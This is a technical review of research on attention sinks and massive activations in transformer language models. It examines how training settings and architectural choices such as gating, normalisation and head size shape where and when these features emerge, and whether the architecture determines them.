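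Gu and colleagues did the first systematic study of this kind. Their default model has a Llama design with ten layers, eight attention heads per layer and about 60 million parameters, excluding embeddings. They trained it on 5 billion tokens from the Pile for 20,000 steps of 1 million tokens, so it saw each token about four times. Its final sink rate was 18.2%.

Sun and colleagues later retrained 7-billion-parameter Llama-style models on 100 billion tokens each. Their list of settings gives 5,000 steps of 2 million tokens, which is 10 billion, but the text and results both give 100 billion. The default model had a sink rate of 46.0% and a largest activation of 3,818. A head counts toward the sink rate if it gives more than 0.3 of its attention, on average, to any token in the first half of a 64-token input. A sink that moves from the first token to the fifth still counts, so these rates aren't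 directly comparable with those of Gu and colleagues.

### Learning rate and amount of training

In the default 60-million-parameter run, sinks emerged between steps 1,000 and 2,000, after 1 to 2 billion tokens. That is close to the likely range for Pythia, but the models are very different, so the agreement may be a coincidence. Learning-rate warm-up ended at step 100, so sinks can form long after it.

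Gu and colleagues found that lower learning rates delayed attention sinks and, even with extra training steps to compensate, left fewer of them at the end. Changing only the batch size had no effect. They then kept the number of steps fixed and reduced the amount of distinct text in stages, from 5 billion tokens to 50 million. With too little text, the sinks disappeared. These models also overfitted, but a further test led the researchers to conclude that overfitting didn't cause the sinks to disappear.

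The larger models also had fewer sinks at low learning rates, and fewer again when the rate was too high:

| Peak learning rate | Perplexity | Sink rate | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000075 | 11.8 | 18.6% | 1,447 |
| 0.00015 | 10.7 | 31.8% | 2,251 |
| 0.0003 (default) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| 0.0006 | 10.0 | 51.5% | 3,773 |
| 0.0012 | 10.2 | 39.2% | 2,723 |

Sun and colleagues take the sink rate as a sign of how well optimisation is going. This may hold when only the peak learning rate varies, as in the table, where the model with the lowest perplexity has the most sinks. But their other runs show that the sink rate isn't a general measure of a model's quality. When they stopped the learning rate from falling after warm-up, the sink rate rose to 56.8% but perplexity worsened to 10.7. A different feed-forward block raised the sink rate to 69.3% and left perplexity unchanged.

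Training on 200 billion tokens instead of 100 billion raised the sink rate to 63.3% but lowered the largest activation to 1,848. This fits the evidence from checkpoints that heads keep turning into sinks late in training, while a massive activation can peak and then shrink. However, the 200-billion-token model was a separate run, so these figures don't show a particular activation shrinking over time.

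### Weight decay and the optimiser

Weight decay isn't necessary for sinks, but a moderate amount increases their number. Gu and colleagues found the following in their small models:

| Weight decay | Sink rate | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.2% | 3.72 |
| 0.1 (default) | 18.2% | 3.73 |
| 0.5 | 41.1% | 3.80 |
| 1.0 | 37.7% | 3.90 |
| 2.0 | 6.1% | 4.23 |
| 5.0 | 0.01% | 5.24 |

The model with a decay of 0.5 had more than twice as many sinks as the default but predicted text slightly less well, which is another reason not to equate sinks with good training. At a decay of 2.0 or more, the model learned poorly and the sinks largely disappeared.

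When Sun and colleagues retrained their 7-billion-parameter model without weight decay, the largest activation rose from 3,818 to 12,275, but the sink rate fell to 33.8%. The larger activation didn't strengthen the sinks, as expected, because once a massive activation dominates the normalised vector, increasing it further barely changes that vector.

McClendon and colleagues tested the effect of weight decay more directly. They continued training their 51-million-parameter model, with and without decay, from a checkpoint near the massive activation's peak. The median activation kept rising without decay, but with decay it fell by 11% at a constant learning rate and by 18% under the usual falling schedule. Decay therefore causes the overall decline in activations in this model, and the falling learning rate strengthens it. The evidence is weaker for the massive activation, which was noisier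 and levelled off at the constant learning rate instead of declining. In complete runs, stronger decay made the massive activation peak earlier, and without decay it hadn't peaked by the end of the run.

They also altered large channels directly and resumed training for 200 to 300 steps. When they set the weights that write the massive activation to zero, training rebuilt it. When they doubled those weights during the period of decline, training reduced the activation again. To test whether this correction was specific to one channel, they enlarged either the massive activation alone or the 16 largest channels together, lengthening the token's vector by the same amount in both cases. Training removed 73% of the excess length in the first case and 71% in the second. Training therefore seems to control the length of the whole vector, at least in a small model whose largest channel isn't yet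 much larger than the rest.

The choice of optimiser affects which channels grow. Adam rescales each weight's gradient separately, so it can favour individual channels over other directions in the residual stream. Su and colleagues link this preference to activation spikes that coincide with sinks. McClendon and colleagues cite a 1.4-billion-parameter model that Park and colleagues trained on 1 trillion tokens with an optimiser chosen to avoid this preference. The model lacked the usual outliers, which suggests that scale doesn't inevitably produce them.

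### Which token becomes the sink?

Changing the training text can move the sink. When Gu and colleagues replaced the first token of every training sequence with a random one, the sink rate rose from 18.2% to 27.0%, so attention to the first token does not depend on its meaning. When the first two tokens were both random, the sink mostly moved to the second, with sink rates of 14.1% there and 2.0% on the first. When only the second was random, the sink stayed on the first. When a fixed token always occupied the second or third position, that token became the sink instead.

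*Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* reports that the end-of-text symbol has a related effect in an ordinary Pythia-410M-style model. When the input had no such symbol, the first token was the strongest sink in 58% of cases. An end-of-text symbol placed halfway through the input became the strongest sink in 91% of cases. Evidently, a token that reliably marks a boundary can replace the first token as the strongest sink.

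Changes to the attention mask show why the sink usually forms at position 0. In one of Gu and colleagues' experiments, the first five tokens formed a prefix that the model didn't have to predict. The sink could form on any one of them, and the massive activation appeared on the same token. In another experiment, each token could attend only to a limited number of recent tokens. Very short windows prevented sinks altogether. With longer windows, sinks still formed on the first token of the text for positions that could reach it, but not on the earliest token in later windows. Being the earliest token in view is therefore not enough. The first token of the text attends only to itself, whereas the earliest token in a later window has already taken in information from the tokens before it.

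Position encodings, which tell a model the order of its tokens, mattered much less. Gu and colleagues trained five models with different position encodings and one with none, and sinks formed in all six.

### Key biases and sigmoid attention

If attention sinks are places to put unwanted attention, a model with a built-in place for it shouldn't need to use the first token as a sink. Gu and colleagues tested this by giving each attention head extra components, such as a key bias, which is a learned key that doesn't belong to any token in the text. In one version, they fixed the key bias's value vector at zero, so attention to it added nothing to the head's output.

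| Addition to the model | Sink rate on the addition | Sink rate on the first token | Massive activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 18.2% | Yes |
| Learned token at the start of every text | 74.1% | 0% | Yes, on the learned token |
| Learned key and value in each head | 72.8% | 0.04% | No |
| Learned key with a zero value | 73.3% | 0% | No |
| Learned value only | – | 17.5% | Yes |

All five models predicted text about equally well. A key was enough to absorb the sink, whereas a value alone had almost no effect. The learned token at the start took over the sink but still developed massive activations. Like any other token, it has to pass through the layers before a head can compute its key. A key bias supplies the key directly, so the model doesn't need an enormous activation to produce one.

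This result also fits Chen and colleagues' theory that sinks concentrate gradients on a token and massive activations dampen those gradients. When attention goes to a key bias instead, the gradients go to a parameter outside the residual stream, so they don't concentrate on any token's vector.

The bias replaces the first token as the sink only when its value vector is small. Gu and colleagues fixed the bias's value vector at different lengths along one channel. At length 1, the bias was the sink in 70.0% of heads. At length 20, it was the sink in 1.5%, the first token was again the sink in 25.9%, and massive activations returned. The heads evidently put attention where it has little effect on their output, much as the do-nothing explanation predicts.

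A more radical change is to replace softmax with sigmoid attention, which converts each score independently into a number between zero and one. A head can then give every token almost no weight, so it doesn't need somewhere to put unneeded attention. With sigmoid attention, the small model's sink rate was 0.4%. When Gu and colleagues divided the sigmoid weights by their sum, it rose to 30.2%. In this comparison, the increase therefore comes from forcing the weights to sum to one, rather than from the exponential in softmax.

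The result held at 1 billion parameters, where sigmoid attention cut the sink rate from 45.1% to 2.5% and prevented massive activations. Validation loss was slightly worse, at 3.10 compared with 3.07. Unnormalised weights need not sum to one, so the researchers divided them by their sum when measuring the sink rate, but not when running the model. The low rates therefore mean that the first token did not receive a disproportionate share of the total attention.

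### Normalisation and feed-forward blocks

Sun and colleagues focused on the parts of the model that produce and preserve massive activations. In a pre-norm model, a block can add an arbitrarily large value to the residual stream. Sandwich normalisation also rescales each block's output before it is added, which limits how much each block can add. In a second version, they applied the attention block's input normalisation only to the queries and keys. They also tried DynamicTanh, which replaces normalisation with an S-shaped function that squashes each number separately.

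| Normalisation | Perplexity | Sink rate | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm (default) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Sandwich | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich with query-key normalisation | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

These models kept most or all of their sinks, although their largest activations were 7 to 41 times smaller. The DynamicTanh model is the hardest to reconcile with the usual mechanism, because DynamicTanh treats each channel separately. One huge value therefore can't shrink the others and give the token a nearly constant key. Sun and colleagues found from its attention patterns that the first token still served as the sink, so the model must have learned another way to identify it.

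Whether the massive activations vanished completely depends partly on the definition. Largest values of 520 and 153 are still above the original threshold of 100, but the paper doesn't report the medians needed to check the definition's other condition.

Moving the normalisation can also hide massive activations. In Gu and colleagues' small post-norm model, which normalises the residual stream after each addition, 13.5% of attention heads had sinks. Massive activations were present just before normalisation but not after it.

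The design of the feed-forward block mainly affects how suddenly massive activations appear. When Sun and colleagues replaced the gated block used in Llama with an older ungated design, the largest activation was about the same, at 3,369. It was 688 with a single linear layer, and 637 when extra attention layers replaced all the feed-forward blocks. In these last two models, the activation built up gradually over many layers, and both models had more sinks than the default. Models can therefore produce massive activations without a step-up block, although the block is an efficient way to do so.

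### Reducing the gradients that sinks create

Chen and colleagues kept pre-norm and softmax but changed how gradients pass through the value vectors. Their modification, V-scale, multiplies each value vector v by a factor that depends on its length:

```
new v = v × |v|² / (|v|² + C)
```

C is a learned constant for each head. Long value vectors pass through almost unchanged, while short ones, such as those of sink tokens, shrink further, and so do their gradients. If |v|² is a tenth of C, about 9% of the gradient passes back in directions perpendicular to v, and about 26% along v.

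In a 300-million-parameter model, V-scale lowered the first token's gradient from about 40 times the average of nearby tokens to about 6 times. The attention sinks remained and became slightly stronger in several layers, but the first token's vector was clearly shorter than in the ordinary model. A 1-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern.

V-scale changes both the head's output and the gradients, so either change could have reduced the massive activations. A control that changed only the gradients, leaving the output the same as in ordinary attention, showed a similar reduction and still had substantial attention sinks. This is good evidence that gradients on the value path help massive activations grow. However, the control was tested only at 300 million parameters, and all the models in the study were dense and Llama-like.

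### Head size

Each head represents queries and keys with a fixed number of dimensions, usually 64 or 128. Sun and colleagues expected small heads to form fewer sinks because they have less room to separate the sink's key from all the others. With 32 heads per layer, the sink rate rose steadily with head size:

| Dimensions per head | Sink rate | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
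| 8 | 4.1% | 291 | 11.3 |
| 16 | 9.8% | 315 | 10.8 |
| 32 | 27.9% | 829 | 10.5 |
| 64 | 37.7% | 2,112 | 10.3 |
| 128 (default) | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |

Smaller heads also reduce the total capacity of the attention block, and the smallest model predicted text noticeably worse. To separate the effect of head size from that of capacity, the researchers kept the total at 4,096 dimensions and varied the number of heads. The sink rate was 11.0% with 512 heads of 8 dimensions and 52.1% with 16 heads of 256. Head size therefore matters even at a fixed total capacity, although capacity probably explains part of the difference in the table.

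Gu and colleagues concluded that the multi-head design doesn't affect the emergence of sinks. This is compatible with Sun and colleagues' finding if the first result concerns whether sinks appear at all and the second concerns how many heads develop them. Even the smallest heads in Sun and colleagues' experiments formed some sinks.

### Gated attention

In the most effective kind of gated attention, the model uses a token's current vector to compute a number between zero and one for each channel of the head's output, then multiplies the two. A head with nothing useful to add can close its gate and no longer needs a sink. Sun and colleagues compared several kinds:

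| What the gate depends on | Separate gate for each | Sink rate | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | – | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Token's current vector | Channel | 4.5% | 202 |
| Token's current vector | Head | 6.4% | 186 |
| Token's current vector | Token | 31.2% | 316 |
| Nothing (fixed after training) | Channel | 42.2% | 1,922 |
| Position | – | 41.1% | 1,755 |
| Token's original embedding | – | 31.1% | 1,966 |

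Perplexity stayed between 10.0 and 10.2 throughout. A gate replaces most sinks only if it can respond to the context and control each head separately. A single gate per token turns all the heads up or down together, so it can't turn one head off and leave another on. The model with this kind of gate kept about two thirds of its sinks, yet its largest activation fell by more than 90%. Losing sinks therefore can't fully explain why gated models lose their massive activations.

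*Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* trains two models with the Pythia-410M architecture on 15 billion tokens of educational web text, one ordinary and one with a gate for each channel. The gated model has slightly smaller feed-forward blocks to offset the gate's extra parameters. Across 56 checkpoints, the ordinary model's largest activation, averaged over layers, grew from 8.7 to 320, while the gated model's never exceeded 69.4.

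| At the end of training | Ordinary | Gated |
|---|---|---|
| Average attention to the first token | 0.084 | 0.013 |
| Largest activation, averaged over layers | 320 | 67 |
| First token's value gradient, relative to other tokens | 25.4 | 5.7 |
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text | 29.5 | 28.0 |

On the 512-token test inputs, a head that spreads its attention evenly gives the first token an average of 0.013 of its attention, which is also the gated model's average. The gated model therefore gave the first token no more attention overall than an untrained model would, although individual heads could still differ. The ordinary model's average of 0.084 is well below the usual sink threshold of 0.3 because it includes heads without sinks.

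A pair of 2.8-billion-parameter models gave similar results, with attention to the first token averaging 0.147 without the gate and 0.011 with it. The gate had an even larger effect on activations in two public 1-billion-parameter Qwen models, where the largest activation averaged 11,840 without the gate and 87 with it.

The gate gives heads an alternative to sinks and also weakens the gradients that pass through the heads, so we can't tell from this comparison which effect kept the activations small.

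### Training without short contexts

Early in a text, a model has to predict the next token from only a few earlier ones. Sun and colleagues removed this part of the task by leaving early positions out of the training loss.

| Positions that count towards the loss | Perplexity | Sink rate | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–256 | 12.4 | 42.1% | 5,411 |
| 1–4,096 (default) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
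| 1,024–4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| 1,024–5,120 | 10.1 | 8.0% | 42,365 |
| 2,048–4,096 | 10.6 | 1.2% | 7,193 |
| 2,048–6,144 | 10.0 | 5.8% | 30,634 |

One retraining study concludes that sinks mainly help heads make short-range predictions. A head that puts its spare attention on the first token can use nearby words and ignore distant ones. Changing the maximum context length had little effect on sinks as long as short contexts counted in training. That result fits poorly with Barbero and colleagues' over-mixing theory, which predicts fewer sinks in models trained on shorter texts.

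The collapse in the sink rate may partly reflect how it was measured. According to the paper's appendix, all sink rates come from inputs of 64 tokens. The last four models in the table were never trained to make predictions that early in a text, so their attention heads may behave unusually there. Measuring attention from positions beyond 1,024 would show whether these models lack sinks or have them only in longer texts.

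This objection applies less to the massive activations. They were up to 11 times larger than in the default model, so a finished model can have massive activations without many short-range sinks.

### Do sinks need massive activations?

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues treat massive activations as the common cause of sinks and compression. Sun and colleagues argue that the two phenomena they studied, sinks and massive activations, occur together only because of common design choices. Their own models include every combination:

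| | Large activations | Much smaller activations |
|---|---|---|
| **Many sinks** | Default pre-norm: 46.0%, 3,818 | Sandwich with query-key normalisation: 42.0%, 92 |
| **Few sinks** | Loss from position 1,024: 13.0%, 38,470 | Gate for each channel: 4.5%, 202 |

Both groups can be right, because one describes how a particular trained model works and the other describes what training can produce. In a standard pre-norm model, attention heads can learn to match the nearly constant key that a massive activation produces. Deleting the activation after training, as Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues did in LLaMA3-8B, removes the key those heads learned to match. If the model's design limits massive activations from the first training step, the heads learn to identify the first token in another way.

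The common-cause account isn't equally strong for every pre-norm model. V-scale models use pre-norm and keep their sinks even though their activations are much smaller. When Li suppressed the three largest channels in the fully trained Pythia-410M, attention to the first token didn't fall. A standard design makes it easy for sinks to depend on massive activations, but how much they do has to be tested in each model.

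Chen and colleagues' claim that sinks cause massive activations is also compatible with the common-cause account, because it concerns training, where attention to the first token affects the gradients that shape later weights. The common-cause account describes a single pass through a trained model, where the massive activation comes first and the sink follows in a later layer. Over many training steps, sinks and massive activations could strengthen each other.

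Compression is the least tested of the three phenomena. None of these retraining studies reports the matrix-based entropy of the residual stream with and without the first token. If sandwich normalisation keeps the first token's vector short, that vector can no longer force the entropy down, and its valley should become shallower. The largest activation alone can't show that the vector is short, because a vector can be long without any extreme value. For example, a vector with 4,096 entries of magnitude 10 has a length of 640, while a single entry of 92 on its own gives a length of only 92.

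## Is the organisation learned early or set by architecture?

Training produces massive activations, attention sinks and compression, but the architecture makes them easier to learn and influences where they form. "Set by architecture" can mean that a feature exists at initialisation, that any successful training run produces it, that it always forms in the same place, or that a model's shape predicts it. Checkpoints show that the features are absent at initialisation, and retraining experiments show that not every successful training run of a transformer produces them. Whether they always form in the same place is still unknown, because hardly any studies have compared runs with different random seeds. The evidence that a model's shape predicts them comes from only nine models.

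### Are they present at initialisation?

Massive activations, attention sinks and the compression valley are all absent before training. Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues compared every layer of Pythia-14M, 1.4B and 12B at steps 0 and 143,000 and found massive activations only at step 143,000. At step 1, Pythia 1B has no sink heads, and the Pythia models tested have no compression valley.

An untrained model already processes the first token differently, because that token's attention output isn't an average over several tokens. Peng and colleagues trace the first-token sink to a circuit in two blocks that uses this difference and does not depend on the token's meaning. The architecture therefore creates a small asymmetry at step 0, but the weights that turn it into a sink have to be learned.

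### Does every successful training run produce them?

Models with sigmoid attention or suitable gates have few sinks and predict text about as well as ordinary ones, so transformers don't need sinks to train successfully. It is more plausible that sinks and massive activations nearly always arise when developers train the standard design, with softmax attention and pre-norm, in the usual way.

Two studies support this by removing a supposed cause and finding that the feature still appears. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* identifies three components that together produce the sink in GPT-2. But architectures missing any one of them still develop sinks, so training must be able to produce sinks in more than one way.

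*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) tests whether massive activations arise because the residual stream serves too many functions at once. Its models, with 160 and 290 million parameters, had a separate, protected representation used only to produce the answer. A massive activation formed there too, on the start token and in a fixed channel. Pushing this representation to be sparse made the activation stronger. This is good evidence that this design change doesn't remove massive activations, but other changes do, so "architecturally robust" can't mean robust to every architecture.

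The optimiser also matters. When Guo and colleagues trained their three-layer toy models with plain gradient descent instead of Adam, keeping the architecture the same, the long first-token vector disappeared but the sinks remained. McClendon and colleagues also cite earlier work that ruled out layer normalisation and rounding errors as the reason outliers line up with individual channels, and attributed the alignment to the way Adam rescales each weight separately. So if massive activations are close to inevitable, it is because of the combination of architecture and training method.

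### Does the architecture fix where they form?

In Pythia-410M, the transition falls at layer 5 for every prompt. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues take this to suggest "an architectural rather than input-dependent mechanism". But a trained model's weights, like its architecture, stay the same from one prompt to the next, so the result shows that the trained weights fix the transition at layer 5. To find out whether the architecture does, researchers would have to retrain it from a different seed and see whether the transition still falls at layer 5.

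The channels that carry massive activations show why this matters. McClendon and colleagues found the same three largest channels on ten unrelated passages of text, so these channels don't depend on the input either. When they compared training runs, however, most of the channels changed, and no two Pythia-410M runs had any in common:

| Model | Seed | Three largest channels on the sink token |
|---|---|---|
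| Pythia-410M | Default | 357, 130, 966 |
| Pythia-410M | 1 | 110, 345, 27 |
| Pythia-410M | 2 | 424, 584, 216 |
| Their 51M model | 1337 | 207, 399, 308 |
| Their 51M model | 2024 | 263, 114, 399 |

If three of the 1,024 channels were drawn at random for each Pythia-410M run, there would be about a 97% chance that no two of the three runs shared a channel. The two small models share channel 399, which would happen by chance about 2% of the time, but a single pair of runs is too little evidence to conclude much from this.

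We should expect channel numbers to vary, because nothing in the design distinguishes channel 357 from channel 110. If we swap the two everywhere, in the embedding table and in every matrix that reads from the residual stream or writes to it, the network computes exactly the same function. Random initialisation favours neither channel, so which one develops the massive activation must depend on chance in the training run. In the 51-million-parameter model, the largest activation moved from channel 221 to 308 and then to 207, where it stayed from about step 5,000.

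Unlike channels, layers aren't interchangeable, because layer 5 always receives the output of layer 4. An architecture could therefore favour a particular layer, though not a particular channel. The table above contains no evidence on whether it favours a layer.

There is little direct evidence on layers. McClendon and colleagues report that the layer where the massive activation first appears, the position of the sink token and the number of channels involved (one to three) all vary between seeds. They don't list the layers, so the variation could be a single layer or half the network. Still, this is the best available evidence against the idea that the architecture alone fixes the location.

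There is also some indirect evidence that architecture plays a role. In Sun and colleagues' measurements, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B both write their massive activation in the seventh layer, although one has 36 layers and the other 40. The models differ in width and were trained separately, so an accident of initialisation is unlikely to explain the match. But they have the same developer and similar training data, so the data or the training method could explain it instead.

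### What have repeated runs measured?

Researchers could run a better test with models that are already public, by putting the same prompts through all ten *PolyPythias* runs of Pythia-410M and recording the length of the first token's vector and the sink rate after every layer. No published study appears to have done this. If the transition fell at layer 5 in all ten runs, the seed would be an unlikely explanation for its position. If the layer varied widely between runs, the transition at layer 5 would be specific to one set of weights.

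Even if all ten runs agreed perfectly, the training data could explain the agreement, because every run uses the Pile. Disagreement would also be hard to interpret, because each seed changes both the initial weights and how documents are shuffled and packed into training sequences.

The closest completed study, Trott's *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025), examines heads that attend to the previous token. It separates the question of when a component develops from where it sits in the model, and tests both on nine seeds of Pythia at each of four sizes, from 14M to 410M parameters. Strong attention to the previous token emerged at around step 1,000 in all of them, slightly earlier in the larger models. The training curves of same-size seeds had an average pairwise correlation of 0.99.

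The layers were less consistent than the timing. In Pythia-14M, which has only six layers, these heads tended to form in layer 3 in some runs and in layer 4 in others. So a feature can form at a predictable time even when its layer varies. The near-perfect correlation somewhat overstates how consistent the timing was, because any two curves that stay flat and then jump in the same interval will correlate strongly, and Pythia has no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000.

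Individual heads probably vary even more. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) compared repeated training runs of GPT-like models and found that heads in the middle layers were the least consistent, especially in deeper models. The residual stream was much more consistent than the heads. Sinks first formed in the middle layers of Pythia 1B and OLMoE, so a particular head that becomes a sink in one run is unlikely to do so in another.

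Pythia-410M, the model behind much of the checkpoint evidence, may also be a poor guide to timing. *PolyPythias* divided each training run into phases using summary statistics of its weights. The first phase change came at step 2,000 in every 160M run. In the 410M runs it came at step 18,000 on average, with a standard deviation of 22,600 steps, even excluding two unstable runs. This shows how much the 410M model's development can differ between seeds, although the phase changes don't mark the onset of sinks.

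### Are the first two layers off limits?

Xu found no first-token heads in layers 0 and 1 of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B or OLMoE at any checkpoint tested, and calls this "an architectural floor, not a learned outcome". Xu's reasoning is that these heads are absent from the start of training to the end, in both dense and mixture-of-experts models.

The same reasoning would imply that Pythia 1B's architecture prevents sinks in layers 2 and 3, since those layers also have none throughout training. Yet in the finished OLMo 1B, 14 of the 16 heads in layer 2 and all 16 in layer 3 are sinks. OLMoE's layer 2 had none for about half of its 5,100-billion-token training run and then acquired some. If training had stopped at 2,000 billion tokens, that layer would have met Xu's test for an architectural limit. When a layer has no sinks for a whole run, the reason may be only that training never favoured them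 there, or hadn't yet.

Xu explains the floor by arguing that a sink has no use until at least two layers have mixed the tokens. This doesn't distinguish between a layer that can't form a sink and one that gains nothing from forming it. Only the inability would be a limit set by the architecture, because whether a layer gains from a sink depends on the training loss.

In layer 0, the architecture of Xu's three models gives a head little information with which to identify an ordinary first token, because all three encode position as the distance between two tokens. But this obstacle depends on the design and the input. GPT-2 adds a separate learned vector for each position, which marks the first token from the outset. A special start symbol also removes the obstacle, as in Llama-3.1-8B, where Guo and colleagues found sink heads in layer 0.

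For layer 1 the obstacle is weaker still, because the attention in layer 0 has already treated the first token differently. Whether sinks form there may depend on where training puts the massive activation. Xu cites Llama-2-7B, where Xiao and colleagues saw strong attention to the initial tokens only above the bottom two layers. In that model, the feed-forward block of layer 1 writes the massive activation after the attention in layers 0 and 1, so the heads in layer 2 are the first that can use it.

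LLaMA3-8B may be a counterexample. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues used ablation to trace its massive activation to the feed-forward block of layer 0, so layer 1 already receives the oversized vector and its heads could form a sink. If they do, the floor is one layer lower than Xu's, and the location of the step-up block determines it. Counting the sink heads in each layer, with and without the start symbol, would settle this.

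### Can a model's shape predict the growth curve?

Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues make the strongest claim for architecture. They conclude that the emergence of massive activations is "governed by model design" and that developers could anticipate and perhaps control it before training. They fitted a five-parameter curve to the growth of the largest-to-median ratio in each of 188 Pythia layers. They then tried to predict those parameters from the layer's position and the model's depth, width and head count, mostly expressed as ratios such as heads per channel.

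They fitted five regression methods to 80% of the layers and tested them on the other 20%. Two methods were linear, and three combined many decision trees. The table gives the best test score (R²) for each of these two types. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average.

| Parameter | What it controls | Best linear method | Best tree method |
|---|---|---|---|
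| K | Level the ratio finally approaches | 0.405 | 0.847 |
| λ | How soon the decay takes over | 0.031 | 0.664 |
| A | Height of the curve | 0.195 | 0.476 |
| t₀ | Starting point on the curve | 0.100 | 0.447 |
| γ | Speed of movement along the curve | 0.056 | 0.055 |

The final level looks fairly predictable, but the timing does not. No method could predict γ, and halving γ doubles the time to the peak when the other parameters are fixed. The paper's abstract nevertheless reports "moderate accuracy for emergence timing", which can only refer to λ and t₀. The paper later acknowledges that timing may depend on optimisation or data order.

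Even the score for K is less impressive than it looks, because neighbouring layers of one model have similar curves, so the 188 layers aren't independent examples. If the split was random, a test layer with a neighbour on each side had a 96% chance of having at least one of them in the training set.

Suppose K had nothing to do with architecture, and each model drew one random value that all its layers shared. Width, depth and head count together identify every Pythia model, so a decision tree could learn nine values and look up the right one for each test layer. It would score close to 1 but couldn't predict K for a tenth model. The real layers within a model do differ, and the methods also used each layer's position, so recognising the model doesn't explain the whole score. But with a random split, we can't tell how much of the 0.847 it does explain.

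The published shapes of the nine models show how little there is to learn from:

| Model | Layers | Channels | Heads per layer | Channels per head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 6 | 128 | 4 | 32 |
| 70M | 6 | 512 | 8 | 64 |
| 160M | 12 | 768 | 12 | 64 |
| 410M | 24 | 1,024 | 16 | 64 |
| 1B | 16 | 2,048 | 8 | 256 |
| 1.4B | 24 | 2,048 | 16 | 128 |
| 2.8B | 32 | 2,560 | 32 | 80 |
| 6.9B | 32 | 4,096 | 32 | 128 |
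| 12B | 36 | 5,120 | 40 | 128 |

Width, depth and head count mostly increase together across the models. Two pairs (410M and 1.4B, 2.8B and 6.9B) have the same depth and head count but different widths. No two models differ only in depth or only in head count. The peak learning rate also falls, from 0.001 at 70M to 0.00012 at 12B, so an apparent effect of shape could be due to the learning rate.

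Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues single out heads per channel as the main influence on K, with fewer heads giving a higher final ratio. This feature is the inverse of the last column and takes only five values. The direction of the effect is plausible, since Sun and colleagues also found larger massive activations with larger heads when they retrained models with different head sizes, but the size of the effect in Pythia is much less certain.

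The data don't fully support the claim of control. One proposed control is raising the ratio of heads to layers from 0.7 to 1.0, which is supposed to change which layers peak during training. In the Pythia data, this means comparing the 14M, 410M and 1.4B models with the 160M, 2.8B and 6.9B models, and the two groups differ in many other ways. Nobody built models that differed only in this ratio. The researchers also warn that Pythia's designs vary little and that their regressions may not generalise.

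Timing can also change when the model's shape doesn't. In the 51-million-parameter model of McClendon and colleagues, each doubling of weight decay from 0.05 to 0.4 made the massive activation peak earlier by roughly the same number of steps. A formula based only on shape would give the same peak time at every weight decay.

A fairer test would be to fit the regression to eight models and predict every layer of the ninth, repeating this for each model in turn. *PolyPythias* also includes a 31M model that could serve as a new test case, since it isn't among the nine. The repeated runs in *PolyPythias* would show how much K and γ vary between seeds of the same shape, which limits how accurately shape can predict them.

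### Why can't early onset decide the matter?

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues infer from the onset near step 1,000 that the organisation is learned early. It is absent at initialisation, so it is learned, and in Pythia it does appear early. But we can't tell from the timing how much the architecture contributed.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose that a feature starts at a fraction s₀ of the strength at which we would detect it, and grows exponentially at a rate r per step. Then

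```
steps until detection = ln(1/s₀) / r
```

In one invented model, the architecture makes the feature relatively strong at the start, with s₀ = 0.1, but it grows slowly, with r = 0.0023. In another, the feature starts a thousand times weaker, with s₀ = 0.0001, but the training data make it grow faster, with r = 0.0092. Both reach the threshold at about step 1,000, so the onset step alone can't distinguish them. The architecture could also raise r by making each update more effective, and the onset step wouldn't reveal that either.

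Architecture affects how early the attention sink forms. Peng and colleagues pretrained models with two modifications that add no parameters, and in both cases the first-token sink formed sooner than in the ordinary transformer. The modified models also performed better. They still had to learn the sink, but the modifications made it easier to learn.

However, a standard architecture doesn't guarantee that sinks form early. OLMo 1B has softmax attention and a causal mask, as Pythia does, but its first sinks form only after 52 billion tokens. Features without an architectural explanation can also form early. Previous-token heads and induction heads, which have an obvious use in predicting text, appear in Pythia at about the same time as sinks.

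To measure how much the architecture contributes, researchers would need to vary the architecture, data and seed separately. Two architectures, two datasets and three seeds make 12 runs. If sinks formed as early as they do in Pythia, each run could stop after 3,000 steps, and all 12 together would use about a quarter of the compute of one full run at that size. Comparing the runs would show whether the step and layer at which sinks first form depend on the architecture, the data or the seed.
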